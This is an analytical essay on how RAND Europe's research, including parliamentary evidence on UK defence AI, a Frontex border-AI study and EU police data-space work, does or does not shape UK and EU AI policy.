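# RAND Europe's influence on UK and EU AI policy and assessments of its record

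## RAND Europe and the ways its AI work reaches governments

RAND Europe, the European arm of the US research organisation RAND, is a not-for-profit that does policy research for governments, EU bodies, charities and businesses. By RAND's account, the US organisation began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND Europe works on health care, education, defence, crime and employment, and its work in most of these fields now involves artificial intelligence (AI). In the second half of 2026 it had studies of AI in supply chains, AI that directs patients to the right health service, and UK researchers' use of AI. Its *Research Staff* directory has 142 entries.

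Part of this work is meant for the people who decide how the UK and the EU treat AI: ministers, members of parliament, European Commission officials, and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies risks from advanced AI for the British government. It is an open question whether the work changes their decisions and how RAND Europe stands among institutes that offer similar work. The effect of judging the policies of governments that are also its clients is also unsettled.

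### Three legal bodies and a US parent

RAND Europe lists three legal entities under its name: a company in Cambridge, an association in Brussels and a foundation in The Hague. Hans Pung heads all three.

The Cambridge company is a community interest company (CIC), a British form for companies that exist mainly to benefit the public rather than their owners. The Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Information Pack* (2026) sets out the rules. A reasonable person must be able to think that the company's activities benefit the community. An "asset lock" keeps its profits and property in use for that purpose. The company can sell assets at market value or pass them to a charity or similar body, but it can pay its owners little beyond capped dividends. A company that campaigns politically cannot be a CIC. The regulator takes a "light touch", reading each company's annual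 report but not actively looking for problems. CIC status therefore restricts where RAND Europe's profits go and stops it from campaigning, but does not limit who buys its research or on what terms.

The company dates from 1992, became RAND Europe Cambridge Limited in 2002 and took its present name in 2012, according to *RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*, its entry in the official UK register at Companies House. An entry of the same title in CompanyTrack, a commercial database, lists the RAND Corporation, the US parent, as the only shareholder. The asset lock may matter less with RAND as the owner than with a private investor, because it allows transfers to foreign equivalents of a charity if the company's articles name them or the regulator consents. RAND, as a nonprofit, might qualify.

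The Brussels entity is an AISBL, the Belgian form of international non-profit association. According to Lexgo's *Legal Structures for Not‑for‑Profits in Belgium* (2025), an AISBL has a board and a general assembly of members, needs a notary's deed and recognition by royal decree, and may not distribute profits. RAND Europe's association also has a number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy. The Hague entity is a *stichting*, or foundation. According to *Foundation*, by the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce and Statistics Netherlands, a *stichting* has a board and optionally a supervisory board, but no members or shareholders. It may make a profit only if it spends the profit on its stated purpose.

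A registered charity called RAND Europe UK Limited has the same Cambridge address as the company and is easily confused with it. The charity is nearly dormant, with no income and £33 of spending in the year to September 2025, according to OpenCharities' *RAND EUROPE UK LIMITED*.

RAND Europe's parent, RAND, is far larger. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and RAND runs four research centres funded by the US federal government. These figures cover RAND as a whole and do not show who pays for work in Cambridge or Brussels.

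### Three routes to policymakers

A study's independence depends mostly on who chose the question, who paid, and who could have stopped publication. These vary with how the work reaches a government.

In commissioned research, a client pays for a study and sets or agrees its question. RAND Europe offers prospective clients "independent analyses tailored to your specific needs", and RAND describes its topics and questions as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Businesses and non-profits can also commission a research paper through RAND Europe's Partners Network, with publication included.

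It is less clear who decides on publication in the ordinary case. RAND's *Research Integrity* commits the organisation to publish its findings openly and to disclose who funded the research it publishes, with an exception for classified US government work. RAND Europe promises in its research ethics principles to make findings public "wherever possible". That wording leaves room for a client to refuse, and neither statement includes a rule for that case, so presumably the contract settles it. Outsiders can check who funded the published studies but cannot know how many studies stayed private.

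RAND Europe is conducting a series of linked studies for the Strategic Stability Programme of the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. One covers adversarial AI attacks, which are attempts to make an AI system fail or misbehave, for instance by feeding it manipulated data. The researchers examine how such attacks might upset the military balance between states and recommend ways to make them less likely and less damaging.

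RAND Europe also reaches governments through inquiries and consultations. In the UK, a select committee, a group of members of Parliament, investigates a subject or a department and publishes recommendations, which the government is supposed to answer. The committee sets the question, takes written evidence from outsiders, and invites some of them to give oral evidence. In Brussels, the European Commission issues a call for evidence, a public invitation to comment before it proposes a law. RAND Europe is not paid for these submissions, though it may well draw on research that a client has already paid for. A committee decides whether to publish the evidence it receives, and the Commission normally puts responses online. RAND Europe has given evidence on military AI to the House of Commons Defence Committee and to a House of Lords inquiry.

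In self-initiated research, the institute chooses the question, pays for the work with donations, grants or its own money, and decides on publication. RAND uses such funds for projects that are "too new or too urgent" to attract a client. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) appears to be one such study, as its title page names no client. RAND Europe published it jointly with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They reviewed about 300 sources, judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and concluded that Europe is not ready for it. They recommend that the President of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's report on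 EU competitiveness.

The study came out as a RAND Europe report, but its RAND authors give their affiliation as the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, so the line between the European arm and the wider organisation is not sharp in AI work. A study without a client can still have a donor, and RAND counts both grantmakers and clients as sources of its research questions. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* carries a notice that findings do not necessarily reflect the interests of clients, donors or supporters. The notice does not address how far a grant for work on AI risk has already narrowed the choice of question.

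Some work does not fit neatly into any of these routes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three crisis games that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each game, fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands or France played cabinet ministers while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In a second round, a rival model with the same abilities appeared. Anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the ministers lost the leverage they had held over FlowGPT's developer. Because AISI, a government body, helped design the games and officials from other governments played them, officials had already encountered and debated the work before it was published.

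### Four degrees of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a change in the law, and claims about think tanks tend to slide from one to the other. Four degrees keep them apart:

1. An official document mentions the work.
2. The document relies on the work for a fact or an argument.
3. The document contains a traceable recommendation, meaning one that a reader can match to a specific proposal in the institute's earlier work.
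4. A government acts on that recommendation.

Hypothetical uses of the AGI study in Brussels illustrate the four degrees. If a Commission paper listed the study as background reading, that would be the first degree. If the paper used the study's figure that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, that would be the second. A European Parliament resolution urging the Commission President to order an AGI preparedness report would be the third, because Negele and colleagues had asked for this. The fourth would require the President to order the report.

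Counting citations measures only the first two degrees of influence. A citation is evidence that the people who wrote a document knew of a study and perhaps used it, and telling which requires reading the passage. The third degree depends on the content of a recommendation, which may have no footnote. The fourth occurs in a budget, a statute or a minister's instruction, often months later. An institute could collect fifty citations for one handy statistic in reports that recommend the opposite of what it wants. Citation counts can also understate influence, because a ministry that commissioned a private study can act on it and never cite it.

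A match between two recommendations also does not prove that one led to the other. Several institutes may ask for the same thing in the same month, and a committee can think of it independently. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the proposal was specific and few others had already made it. Almost anyone could have called for more AI skills in government, but far fewer were likely to call for a report by the Commission President on the Draghi model.

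The crisis games also make it hard to attribute policy ideas to RAND Europe. Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds for deciding when an AI incident becomes a national crisis among their priorities, but the participants, who were government officials, identified those priorities themselves. If the Dutch government adopted such thresholds next year, RAND Europe could fairly claim to have run the exercise that raised them, but not to have come up with the idea.

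### Three views of the record

The most favourable view is that RAND Europe improves policy by giving decision-makers rigorous and impartial evidence. RAND Europe takes this view itself. It writes, "We measure our success by the real-world changes sparked by our research," and describes its policy influence as dialogue with key decision-makers which ensures that evidence guides "strategic policy conversations". It refers readers to its latest annual review, *Spotlight 2025–26*, for its most recent projects and achievements. In the 2023–24 edition it called its work "quality, impartial, trusted and impact-focused", and a year later it placed that work "at the forefront" of developments that included the safe management of new technology.

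These claims differ in strength, since guiding a conversation is second-degree influence at most, while changing real-world policy would be fourth-degree. RAND Europe makes both claims in its self-description but cites no law or government decision there to support either. That is normal for such a page, but the evidence must therefore come from elsewhere, above all from the documents of the governments and committees that received the work.

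A more sceptical view is that policy would look much the same without RAND Europe, because others would have done similar work. Governments and EU agencies buy studies from many institutes, universities and consultancies, and committees hear dozens of witnesses. On this view, someone else would have done the study for Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, or sent the committee a similar submission. No named person or body appears to have argued this about RAND Europe's AI work. It is an inference from the record, the way public bodies buy research and the number of other witnesses. It could be right even if RAND Europe is highly competent.

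The third view is that dependence on clients limits what RAND Europe can say. The client chooses the question, pays for the answer, and may have more contracts to award next year. Even if nobody falsifies anything, some questions may never get asked and some conclusions may be softened. People have long made this argument about commissioned research in general, but there is little published criticism of RAND Europe's AI work on these grounds, and the argument is mostly inferred from its income and contracts. *RAND Europe*, a brief profile on InfluenceWatch, a US website that covers nonprofits and pressure groups, contains no criticism.

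RAND's answer to the charge is that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains its staff to avoid them, requires disclosure, and puts its reports through quality review. In its values charter, RAND Europe undertakes to follow the best evidence "wherever it leads" and, under a heading for service, aims to make a difference "to society and to our clients". The two aims no doubt usually go together. The dependence view is about the cases where they do not, which are hard to find from outside because there is no document recording a question that a client never asked.

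## The view that its evidence shapes UK policy, tested on Parliament's inquiries

The best evidence that RAND Europe shapes UK AI policy comes from a House of Commons inquiry. In December 2023 a sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee began examining whether the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and British industry could develop AI for the armed forces. RAND Europe sent written evidence a month later. James Black, an assistant director of its defence and security research group, testified on the first panel, on 20 February 2024.

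The general election of July 2024 came before the sub-committee could report, so the new House of Commons Defence Committee took over the evidence and published the report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), on 10 January. Only three of the committee's eleven members had been present when Black spoke. One of them, Emma Lewell-Buck, had chaired that session, and she presented the report to the Commons three days after publication, according to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

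### The strongest case

The House of Commons Defence Committee relied on RAND Europe more than on most of its sources. It received 22 written submissions and cites RAND Europe's in ten footnotes, as many as it gives those from the AI company Adarga and the individual contributor Keith Dear. The only submission it cites more often is from Faculty, another AI company, with fourteen. In its argument, the committee names Black in nine paragraphs, about as often as the two witnesses who sat beside him. It names Simona Soare of Lancaster University in ten and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal at the think tank Policy Exchange, in eight.

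Black's clearest contribution was about the MOD's bargaining power. The MOD can influence what large arms companies such as BAE Systems make because it is their main customer, but an AI company with many civilian customers has much less reason to accommodate it. Jouan, Palicka and Black had made the same point in January 2024 in *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, citing two RAND reports from 2022, one of which Black co-wrote. The committee set out the argument, attributing it to Black, and in its closing conclusions told the MOD to become a "more appealing and effective partner" for AI companies.

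That argument appears in RAND's research, then in the written and oral evidence, and finally in a conclusion that MPs adopted. It is probably the best single example for the favourable view. It is still second-degree influence, because the committee adopted a line of reasoning and not a specific proposal. Other witnesses had also told the committee, for their own reasons, that the MOD was a difficult customer.

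Black also argued that the MOD is slow because officials worry more about being sacked for a £100 million failure than about quietly losing a military advantage, for which nobody will hold them responsible. Mark Francois, a member of the sub-committee, called this explanation "brilliant". The committee used it alongside Soare's similar point that time lost to caution is also lost military capability, and asked the MOD for specific actions that would let decision-makers take calculated risks. But the MOD had already promised a "cultural shift" of this kind in its procurement policy of February 2024, so the committee was mostly pressing the department to keep that promise.

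Counting how often the committee names Black understates how much it took from him. The committee cites oral evidence by question number, and the three panellists often answered the same question, so a reader needs the transcript, the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), to find out who spoke. Several points that the committee credits to "witnesses", or to nobody, are Black's. He described the basic AI literacy that ordinary staff need, complained that the MOD specifies technical requirements too early, and supplied the phrase "non-financial drivers" for what the MOD can offer recruits whom it cannot pay well.

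Some of the committee's question numbers also do not match the published transcript, so a tally of influence by question number would credit the wrong people. The committee cites question 32 for "non-financial drivers", which Black said in answer to question 35, and question 3 for a remark about drones that Stringer made at question 22.

### Where the facts came from

The written evidence looks less impressive once its contents are traced. Six of the ten footnotes are in a four-page chapter on the size and strengths of the UK's AI sector, and RAND Europe had taken most of the facts they support from other sources.

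The committee wrote, for example, that RAND Europe "reported that the UK has the third largest number of AI firms worldwide". Jouan and colleagues had cited a footnoted source for this rather than counting firms themselves. The source was *Ranked: Artificial Intelligence Startups, by Country*, a 2023 article by Alan Kennedy for Visual Capitalist, a website that publishes charts. The article's title refers to start-ups, which are only some of a country's AI firms. The defence publisher Janes then repeated the ranking in *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped*, its news story about the committee's report. RAND Europe had passed on a ranking it did not produce, and the ranking had gained the authority of a parliamentary committee.

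The committee also cites RAND Europe for other facts that RAND Europe took from elsewhere. The UK's tenth place in achieved computing performance came from the OECD, and the point about the UK's strong regulation and rule of law came from a British government policy statement.

In the oddest case, the committee reports RAND Europe's observation that technical knowledge of AI in the MOD sits mainly in its science laboratory and its Defence AI Centre, while senior officers elsewhere have the power to decide what to buy. Jouan and colleagues attribute this observation to the Defence Committee's own 2023 report on procurement, so the committee was in effect citing RAND Europe for a point from its own earlier work.

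The committee cites RAND Europe's evidence when it names Microsoft and Amazon as examples of global AI companies with a presence in the UK, but that evidence lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, not Amazon. The error is trivial, but it suggests that a footnote to a think tank may mean little more than that someone remembered reading something similar there.

Writing for RAND Europe, Jouan and colleagues said that of 1,607 specialist AI firms in the UK, 37 per cent worked on software development, 7 per cent on image processing and 6 per cent on autonomy, and that all these fields were "highly relevant to defence". The House of Commons Defence Committee kept the phrase but changed the numbers, putting 33 per cent of firms in computer vision and image processing and 29 per cent in autonomous systems.

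The higher figures appear to come from newer government research, although the committee's footnote cites the same 2022 study that RAND Europe had used. Growth is unlikely to explain a rise from 7 to 33 per cent in about a year. The two sets of figures probably classify firms differently, for instance by counting one firm in several fields. As a result, image processing and autonomy look like small specialities in RAND Europe's evidence but a large part of the industry in the committee's report. The committee kept only RAND Europe's judgement, which few people would dispute, and paired it with different figures.

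All ten footnotes are therefore second-degree influence, and most are a weak form of it. RAND Europe did useful work by reading widely and summarising accurately for a committee with limited time, but the sources were public, and another institute could have assembled the same facts. For example, the committee quoted Keith Dear on the "valley of death", the period in which a young company has a working idea but no paying customer, though RAND Europe also wrote about it.

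### Which recommendations can be traced

One of the committee's 21 recommendations clearly traces to RAND. It concerns AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, whose second "pillar" covers advanced technologies including AI. RAND's *Towards AUKUS Collaboration on Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) proposed multinational research and development centres. The committee credits RAND with the idea, and nine paragraphs later recommends that the government integrate AI research with its two allies, which "could include establishing multinational research centres". Its summary repeats the idea as "multinational centres of excellence".

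This meets the test for a traceable recommendation better than anything else in the inquiry. The proposal was specific, and the committee cited its source and did not attribute the idea to any other contributor. However, the committee presented the centres as something the government "could" do, which is weaker than RAND's proposal. RAND Europe can reasonably claim some of the credit, but the paper was only partly its work. Black told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that he had written it with Australian and US-based RAND colleagues, and the committee's footnote names the RAND Corporation.

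Another recommendation has two halves, which came from different sources. The first, Stringer's idea, would make the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, responsible for their transformation, with AI as a major part of the job. Asked whether the MOD needed a named official for AI, Stringer replied that it "should really be the Chief of the Defence Staff", because an official responsible for AI alone would spend their time at conferences. This would have been a real change, since day-to-day responsibility for AI lay with a civil servant, the MOD's second permanent secretary, according to evidence that James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, gave to MPs in a transcript published by UK Parliament.

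Under the second half, Strategic Command, which serves all the armed forces, would ensure that AI develops coherently across them. This is close to the view of Jouan and colleagues, who saw an "important role" for Strategic Command in "driving coherence" between the services' AI programmes. The committee does not credit them. The resemblance could well be more than chance, but both RAND Europe and the committee may have built on the MOD's 2022 AI strategy, which had already made Strategic Command responsible for integration across the domains of warfare.

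The matches after these two are loose. Jouan and colleagues wanted the officers who run procurement programmes to build AI into their requirements, and the committee wanted the MOD to routinely consider AI when buying equipment. RAND Europe asked for funded support for small AI companies as they grow. The committee proposed a dedicated fund, taken from the existing procurement budget, to turn successful prototypes into equipment the forces use. Black had helped identify the problem by telling MPs that the MOD was good at small experiments and bad at scaling them up. But the fund does not appear in his testimony or in RAND Europe's submission, and several other contributors had described the same problem.

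Black was also one of several witnesses whose evidence pointed towards the recommendation that the MOD publish an action plan for its AI strategy. Black had said that the department did not lack strategy and should concentrate on carrying it out. Soare wanted to know how far the MOD had got with its unpublished implementation plan, and the software company Palantir had written that the MOD's problem was implementation. The committee would very probably have made this recommendation without Black's evidence.

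The committee left out some of what RAND Europe told it. Black told MPs that paying for AI meant cancelling other things, and that the MOD would have to "slay some sacred cows" among its older equipment programmes. This was perhaps his most politically difficult point, and the committee recommended no such cancellations. RAND Europe's submission also argued for regulation that would earn public trust in military AI, and for a process for auditing AI systems in partnership with industry. There was little room for either idea because the committee had decided not to examine ethical questions, which a House of Lords committee had recently covered.

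On AUKUS the committee was selective in a different way, using only the encouraging part of RAND Europe's mixed assessment. It quoted RAND Europe's description of the partnership as "a natural vehicle" for British ambitions in AI. It left out a warning from the same answer, in which Jouan and colleagues said the much larger US technology sector could "cannibalise" the UK's and gave Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as an example. In its conclusion, the committee called AUKUS a "generational opportunity", a phrase that the defence industry's trade body, ADS Group, had used in its evidence.

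The government's reply, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), is dated 4 April. Fourth-degree influence would require more than a favourable reply. The three AUKUS governments would have to set up a research centre of the kind RAND had proposed, or the MOD would have to give Strategic Command the role RAND Europe had described, and do so because of this inquiry. Neither step has been established, so the Commons inquiry supports a claim of third-degree influence at most.

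### The Lords inquiry and later documents

Black also testified to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee's subject was narrower and more contentious than that of the Commons inquiry. It examined weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator, and whether the law and the MOD's procedures can keep them under control. Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, described the session in which Black took part as presenting the perspective of the military technology sector.

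That description is about the closest outside commentary on the two inquiries comes to criticism of RAND Europe, and the criticism is mild. It places Black among the people who develop and promote military technology, whereas RAND Europe presents itself as a neutral source of evidence. RAND Europe does not make weapons, though Black told the Commons sub-committee that he drew on research RAND had done for the MOD. Drone Wars UK used the phrase to describe a whole panel, and was not alleging that Black had said anything false or slanted.

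An invitation to testify shows only that peers wanted to hear from RAND Europe. No one has established a match between Black's testimony and any of the Lords committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations. The Commons committee later quoted testimony to the Lords inquiry on the low pay of technology specialists in the civil service, but the witness was the historian Lawrence Freedman, not Black.

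The government's response would also have limited any witness's influence. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024) sorts the committee's points into four themes: general principles, ethics and law, safeguards against risk, and "enablers". In April 2024 the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, told peers that the government had concurred with the advice in the report's title, to proceed with caution, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). A minister would be unlikely to reject that advice, so his agreement reveals little about the government's view of the recommendations.

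The campaign group Drone Wars UK was less satisfied. Its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) argued that the government had largely restated existing policy and rejected the Lords' more substantial challenges to the MOD. It dismissed the government's reply to the committee's call for better pay to attract AI specialists as "little more than flannel", but conceded that the MOD has little power over government pay scales. Drone Wars UK opposes much of what the MOD does with this technology, so its verdict is partisan. If it is roughly right, though, the Lords inquiry changed policy only a little, and no single witness can have had a larger effect through it.

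In January 2024 Jouan and colleagues at RAND Europe called for robust rules to make military AI transparent and accountable. That November the MOD published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of instructions on how the armed forces should develop and manage AI. The timing is consistent with RAND Europe having influenced the document, but the government was already promising it in February 2024. The campaign group Drone Wars UK wrote then that it and other civil society organisations had "long called for" such guidance. The MOD may have planned the document without influence from either the campaigners or RAND Europe, which works for the MOD.

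RAND Europe's case would be stronger if its evidence had later informed documents outside these two inquiries. The obvious candidates are the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which the Defence Committee hoped to influence with its report, and the September 2026 report on AI by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. No use of RAND Europe's AI work has been established in either, so its evidence can be traced no further into UK policy than the AUKUS research centres.

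## The view that it is one supplier among many in EU policy

RAND Europe's best claim to influence on EU AI policy is a study for the border agency Frontex, whose tasks include following research that could help guard the EU's external borders. RAND Europe says Frontex commissioned the study in November 2019. Frontex had already hired RAND Europe in December 2016 to examine how the EU and others organise research on border security.

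*Artificial Intelligence-based Capabilities for the European Border and Coast Guard* (Silfversten, Huxtable and colleagues, 2021) describes in 167 pages how border guards could use AI and what might stop them. Silfversten and colleagues delivered the final report on 11 September 2020, according to a Frontex letter (2021) answering a document request. Frontex, which holds the copyright, published the report on 26 March 2021 (eucrim, *Study on AI-Based Capabilities for Border Security*).

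### How the researchers assessed border AI

RAND Europe's *How AI can support the European Border and Coast Guard*, a summary of the study, describes its method. The researchers began with case studies, based on interviews and documents, and with horizon scanning, a systematic search for emerging technologies. Experts at a workshop then compared the technologies by how much each would help border guards and how feasible it would be to introduce. For the most important ones, the researchers drew up roadmaps for adoption, using desk research, internal workshops, and interviews with technology experts and prospective users.

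Nine technology areas went through this process:

- automated border control, such as passport gates
- maritime domain awareness, which means tracking activity at sea
- surveillance towers
- small drones
- "heterogeneous" robotic systems, which combine robots of different kinds
- object recognition, for instance to spot suspicious vehicles or cargo
- analysis of geographical data
- prediction of when equipment will need maintenance
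- machine learning optimisation

The experts expected all nine technologies to bring at least a moderate improvement and thought none faced overwhelming barriers. RAND Europe calls this an initial assessment, and it rests on opinion rather than tests of the technologies. It also did little to narrow the options, since none of the nine was ruled out, though they may have been chosen from a longer list. HSToday, a US news site on homeland security, quoted a weaker claim from the report, that people generally believe AI brings "at least an incremental improvement".

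RAND Europe cautiously suggested that Frontex "could consider" closing gaps in knowledge, organisation and evidence, choosing among five possible roles in developing border AI, and assessing what skills it lacked. Almost any later training course or research grant would be consistent with this advice, so its influence is very hard to trace.

### Whether Frontex acted on the study

When Frontex published the report, it said it would use the findings to shape the future of AI in border management, including research projects, according to HSToday. It had the means to do so. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, explains that Frontex has helped choose the topics of the EU's security research programme since 2019. Recent projects under that programme cover maritime surveillance and identity document inspection, and Frontex has used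 its own budget to fund work on drones that detect people crossing land borders. All of this overlaps with RAND Europe's nine areas, but those areas cover so much of what a border agency might want that some overlap was almost guaranteed.

Frontex had probably decided to buy AI tools for maritime use before RAND Europe finished its report. At a meeting of EU officials in May 2021, a Frontex representative named the maritime domain as a key area for AI and said that the agency had already run a trial, then bought and introduced tools. Jones and Lanneau think this may refer to Windward, a company whose software looks for suspicious patterns in shipping. Frontex awarded Windward a €2.6 million contract at the end of 2020, a few months after it received RAND Europe's final report. That timing is consistent with the report having influenced the purchase, but public tenders usually take months,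 and the trial came first.

Frontex's later plans are no more conclusive. In its 2024–26 programme, it promised AI tools for coast guard work and made the use of AI one of its measures of success, but Jones and Lanneau found no meaningful detail there. Frontex (2026) said in April that it would align its future research with a "Capability Roadmap 2037". There is no known connection between that roadmap and the 2021 study.

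The clearest use of the study is in the European Parliament. *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* (Dumbrava, 2021), a background paper by the Parliament's research service, cites it at least three times, chiefly for its list of promising technologies. This is second-degree influence, since Dumbrava relied on the study for facts. Those passages credit the study to Frontex and do not name RAND Europe. A member of the Parliament could have read the findings without learning who produced them, so a search for RAND Europe's name in EU documents will miss some of its influence.

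### How to use border AI, or whether to

Frontex wanted to know how border guards could "maximise the opportunity" that AI offers. The four research questions followed from that: what AI border agencies use now, what new systems they might use, where they might use them, and what steps they would need to take. None was about whether a border agency should use a particular system.

RAND Europe lists "ethics, human rights and regulatory barriers" among the obstacles to adopting AI, alongside high costs, skills shortages and dependence on suppliers outside the EU. It lists growing public acceptance of AI as something that helps adoption. This framing treats a rights problem as something to overcome and leaves no room for the objection that a system should not exist.

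In the report's defence, Frontex also asked how it could support "ethical and secure AI", and the researchers named both algorithmic bias and human rights as barriers. One of them, Linda Slapakova, went further in *How the EU Can Overcome Barriers to Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a RAND commentary she wrote two months after Frontex published the report. She acknowledged the criticism that border AI may undermine human rights and privacy, and called for comprehensive risk assessments. She also warned that developers often evaluate these systems in controlled settings, so agencies cannot tell how they would perform in the field. A border agency can also reasonably ask how to do its job better and leave legislators to decide what to forbid.

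Still, the choice of question mattered, as Dumbrava's paper shows. He wrote about the same subject within months of the Frontex study, but for a parliament that had to decide what to allow. He doubted the scientific basis of software that claims to detect emotions, argued that even an accurate and unbiased system can threaten privacy, and warned against treating technology as neutral. The two documents do not contradict each other, but someone who read only the Frontex study would see nine promising technologies and a list of problems to fix.

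### What critics of border AI have said

The objection to the study's framing is inferred from its questions, and no published critic appears to have made it about this study. Jones and Lanneau come closest. They name RAND Europe with EY, Unisys, PwC and Deloitte among the companies that write policy studies on police and border AI for the European Commission. They argue that in practice such studies seem largely to lend "a veneer of independence and impartiality" to proposals that are more or less settled, and that the studies mostly reflect the views of officials because officials are the people researchers tend to interview.

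This is a rare case of direct published criticism of RAND Europe's AI work, but RAND Europe is one of five names in a list. Jones and Lanneau do not discuss the Frontex study in their sections on Frontex. Their long annex lists uses of AI proposed in official studies, and it draws on work by Deloitte and by EU agencies other than Frontex. Statewatch has also examined a 2022 Frontex report on biometrics, which is a different document from the Frontex study.

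Jones and Lanneau are much harsher about Frontex, RAND Europe's client. They accuse it of complicity in abuse because its drones find boats in the Mediterranean that the Libyan coast guard then intercepts, returning the passengers to mistreatment in Libya. The charge is not against RAND Europe, but it shows why the missing question matters, since a surveillance drone with no technical faults would be better at finding those boats.

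### A data space for the police

The "veneer" charge can be tested against a second commissioned study. The European Commission wanted a "Security Data Space for Innovation", a system through which police forces could share data to train and test AI tools. EY and RAND Europe's *Study to support the technical, legal and financial conceptualisation* (2023) examined how it might work. EY is one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms.

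The dates support the critics, because the Commission had long since decided that it wanted a data space for law enforcement by the time of EY and RAND Europe's summary. According to Jones and Lanneau, the Commission had mentioned the data space in February 2020 and announced it more firmly a year later. It had published its *Call for proposals on data sets for the European Data Space for innovation* (2022) by January 2022. A larger call followed in February, for a project costing about €8 million, of which the Commission would pay up to half, but it attracted no proposals. EY and RAND Europe's summary is dated 20 February 2023, and its title page describes it as supporting another call for proposals.

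According to Jones and Lanneau, EY and RAND Europe found that law enforcement was not a high priority in national AI strategies and that police forces made little use of data for innovation. These findings count somewhat against the charge, because a client that wanted only respectable cover would be unlikely to hope for them.

RAND Europe may also have influenced the Commission's plan for the data space. EY and RAND Europe said that it could begin as a basic version and grow into an advanced one. In March 2023 the Commission offered €1 million for preparatory work and said that the data space needed "incremental development". The money went to TESSERA, a project that started in March 2024 and whose seven members include the Spanish interior ministry and the Greek police. This links RAND Europe more closely to a spending decision than the Frontex study does. But starting small is standard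 advice for any software project, the Commission had its own reason to shrink the plan after a call drew no bidders, and RAND Europe would share any credit with EY.

According to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research funding, the Commission added a link to the study's results in the text of a call for the security data space four days after the date on the summary. The link shows that the Commission wanted applicants to read the study, which is direct influence, but the Commission had paid for the work it was citing.

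### Other firms studying the same subjects

The EU also asked other organisations about both subjects. Dumbrava lists a Deloitte study for the Commission on AI in border control, migration and security, published in May 2020, while RAND Europe was still working for Frontex. The consultancy Ecorys studied an AI tool for forecasting migration the same year. M. J. Flynn's study of data spaces for law enforcement dates from June 2020, well before EY and RAND Europe took up the idea. Frontex hoped to find "synergies" with other AI studies under way in the EU, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

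In these studies, Deloitte concentrated on paperwork and decisions, such as chatbots for applicants and software that sorts visa applications by risk, while RAND Europe gave much of its attention to equipment such as towers and drones. The difference came largely from what each client needed. If RAND Europe had declined the Frontex contract, Frontex could have put the same four questions to Deloitte or Ecorys and would probably have received a similar list of technologies. Jones and Lanneau call EY and RAND Europe "two international consultancy firms". The phrase leaves out RAND Europe's non-profit status but describes its role in this market accurately enough.

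### Advice that nobody ordered

RAND Europe also sends the Commission advice without a contract. In April 2025 the Commission issued a call for evidence on a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to strengthen Europe's data centres and computing power for AI. In *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act Call for Evidence*, Shamir and Negele (2025) assessed the planned law's aims and recommended a strategy for AI computing power, based partly on forecasts of AI's future capabilities. They also considered what those capabilities would mean for the EU's role in developing and governing AI.

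The Commission published the response on its website, but no one has established a match between its recommendations and the Commission's later text. Support for more computing power would not count as a match, because the Commission had made that a purpose of the law before it asked for comments.

No known EU document cites RAND Europe's 2025 report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, treats loss of control as one of the main risks from such models. Many researchers do too, so the shared concern is not evidence that the AI Office got it from RAND Europe.

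### The AI Office's safety tender

In 2025 the AI Office went looking for outside experts to help it judge the risks of general-purpose AI models. The contracts were worth €9 million in total, and bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), the tender notice, divides the work into six lots:

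1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. "sociotechnical" risks
6. software and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves

The contractor for each of the five risks runs workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might occur and how much risk is too much. It also builds private tests of AI models, carries out special investigations on request, and regularly briefs officials on new models and incidents. The contractors therefore discuss AI risk with the regulator repeatedly over several years, an opportunity that no published report offers.

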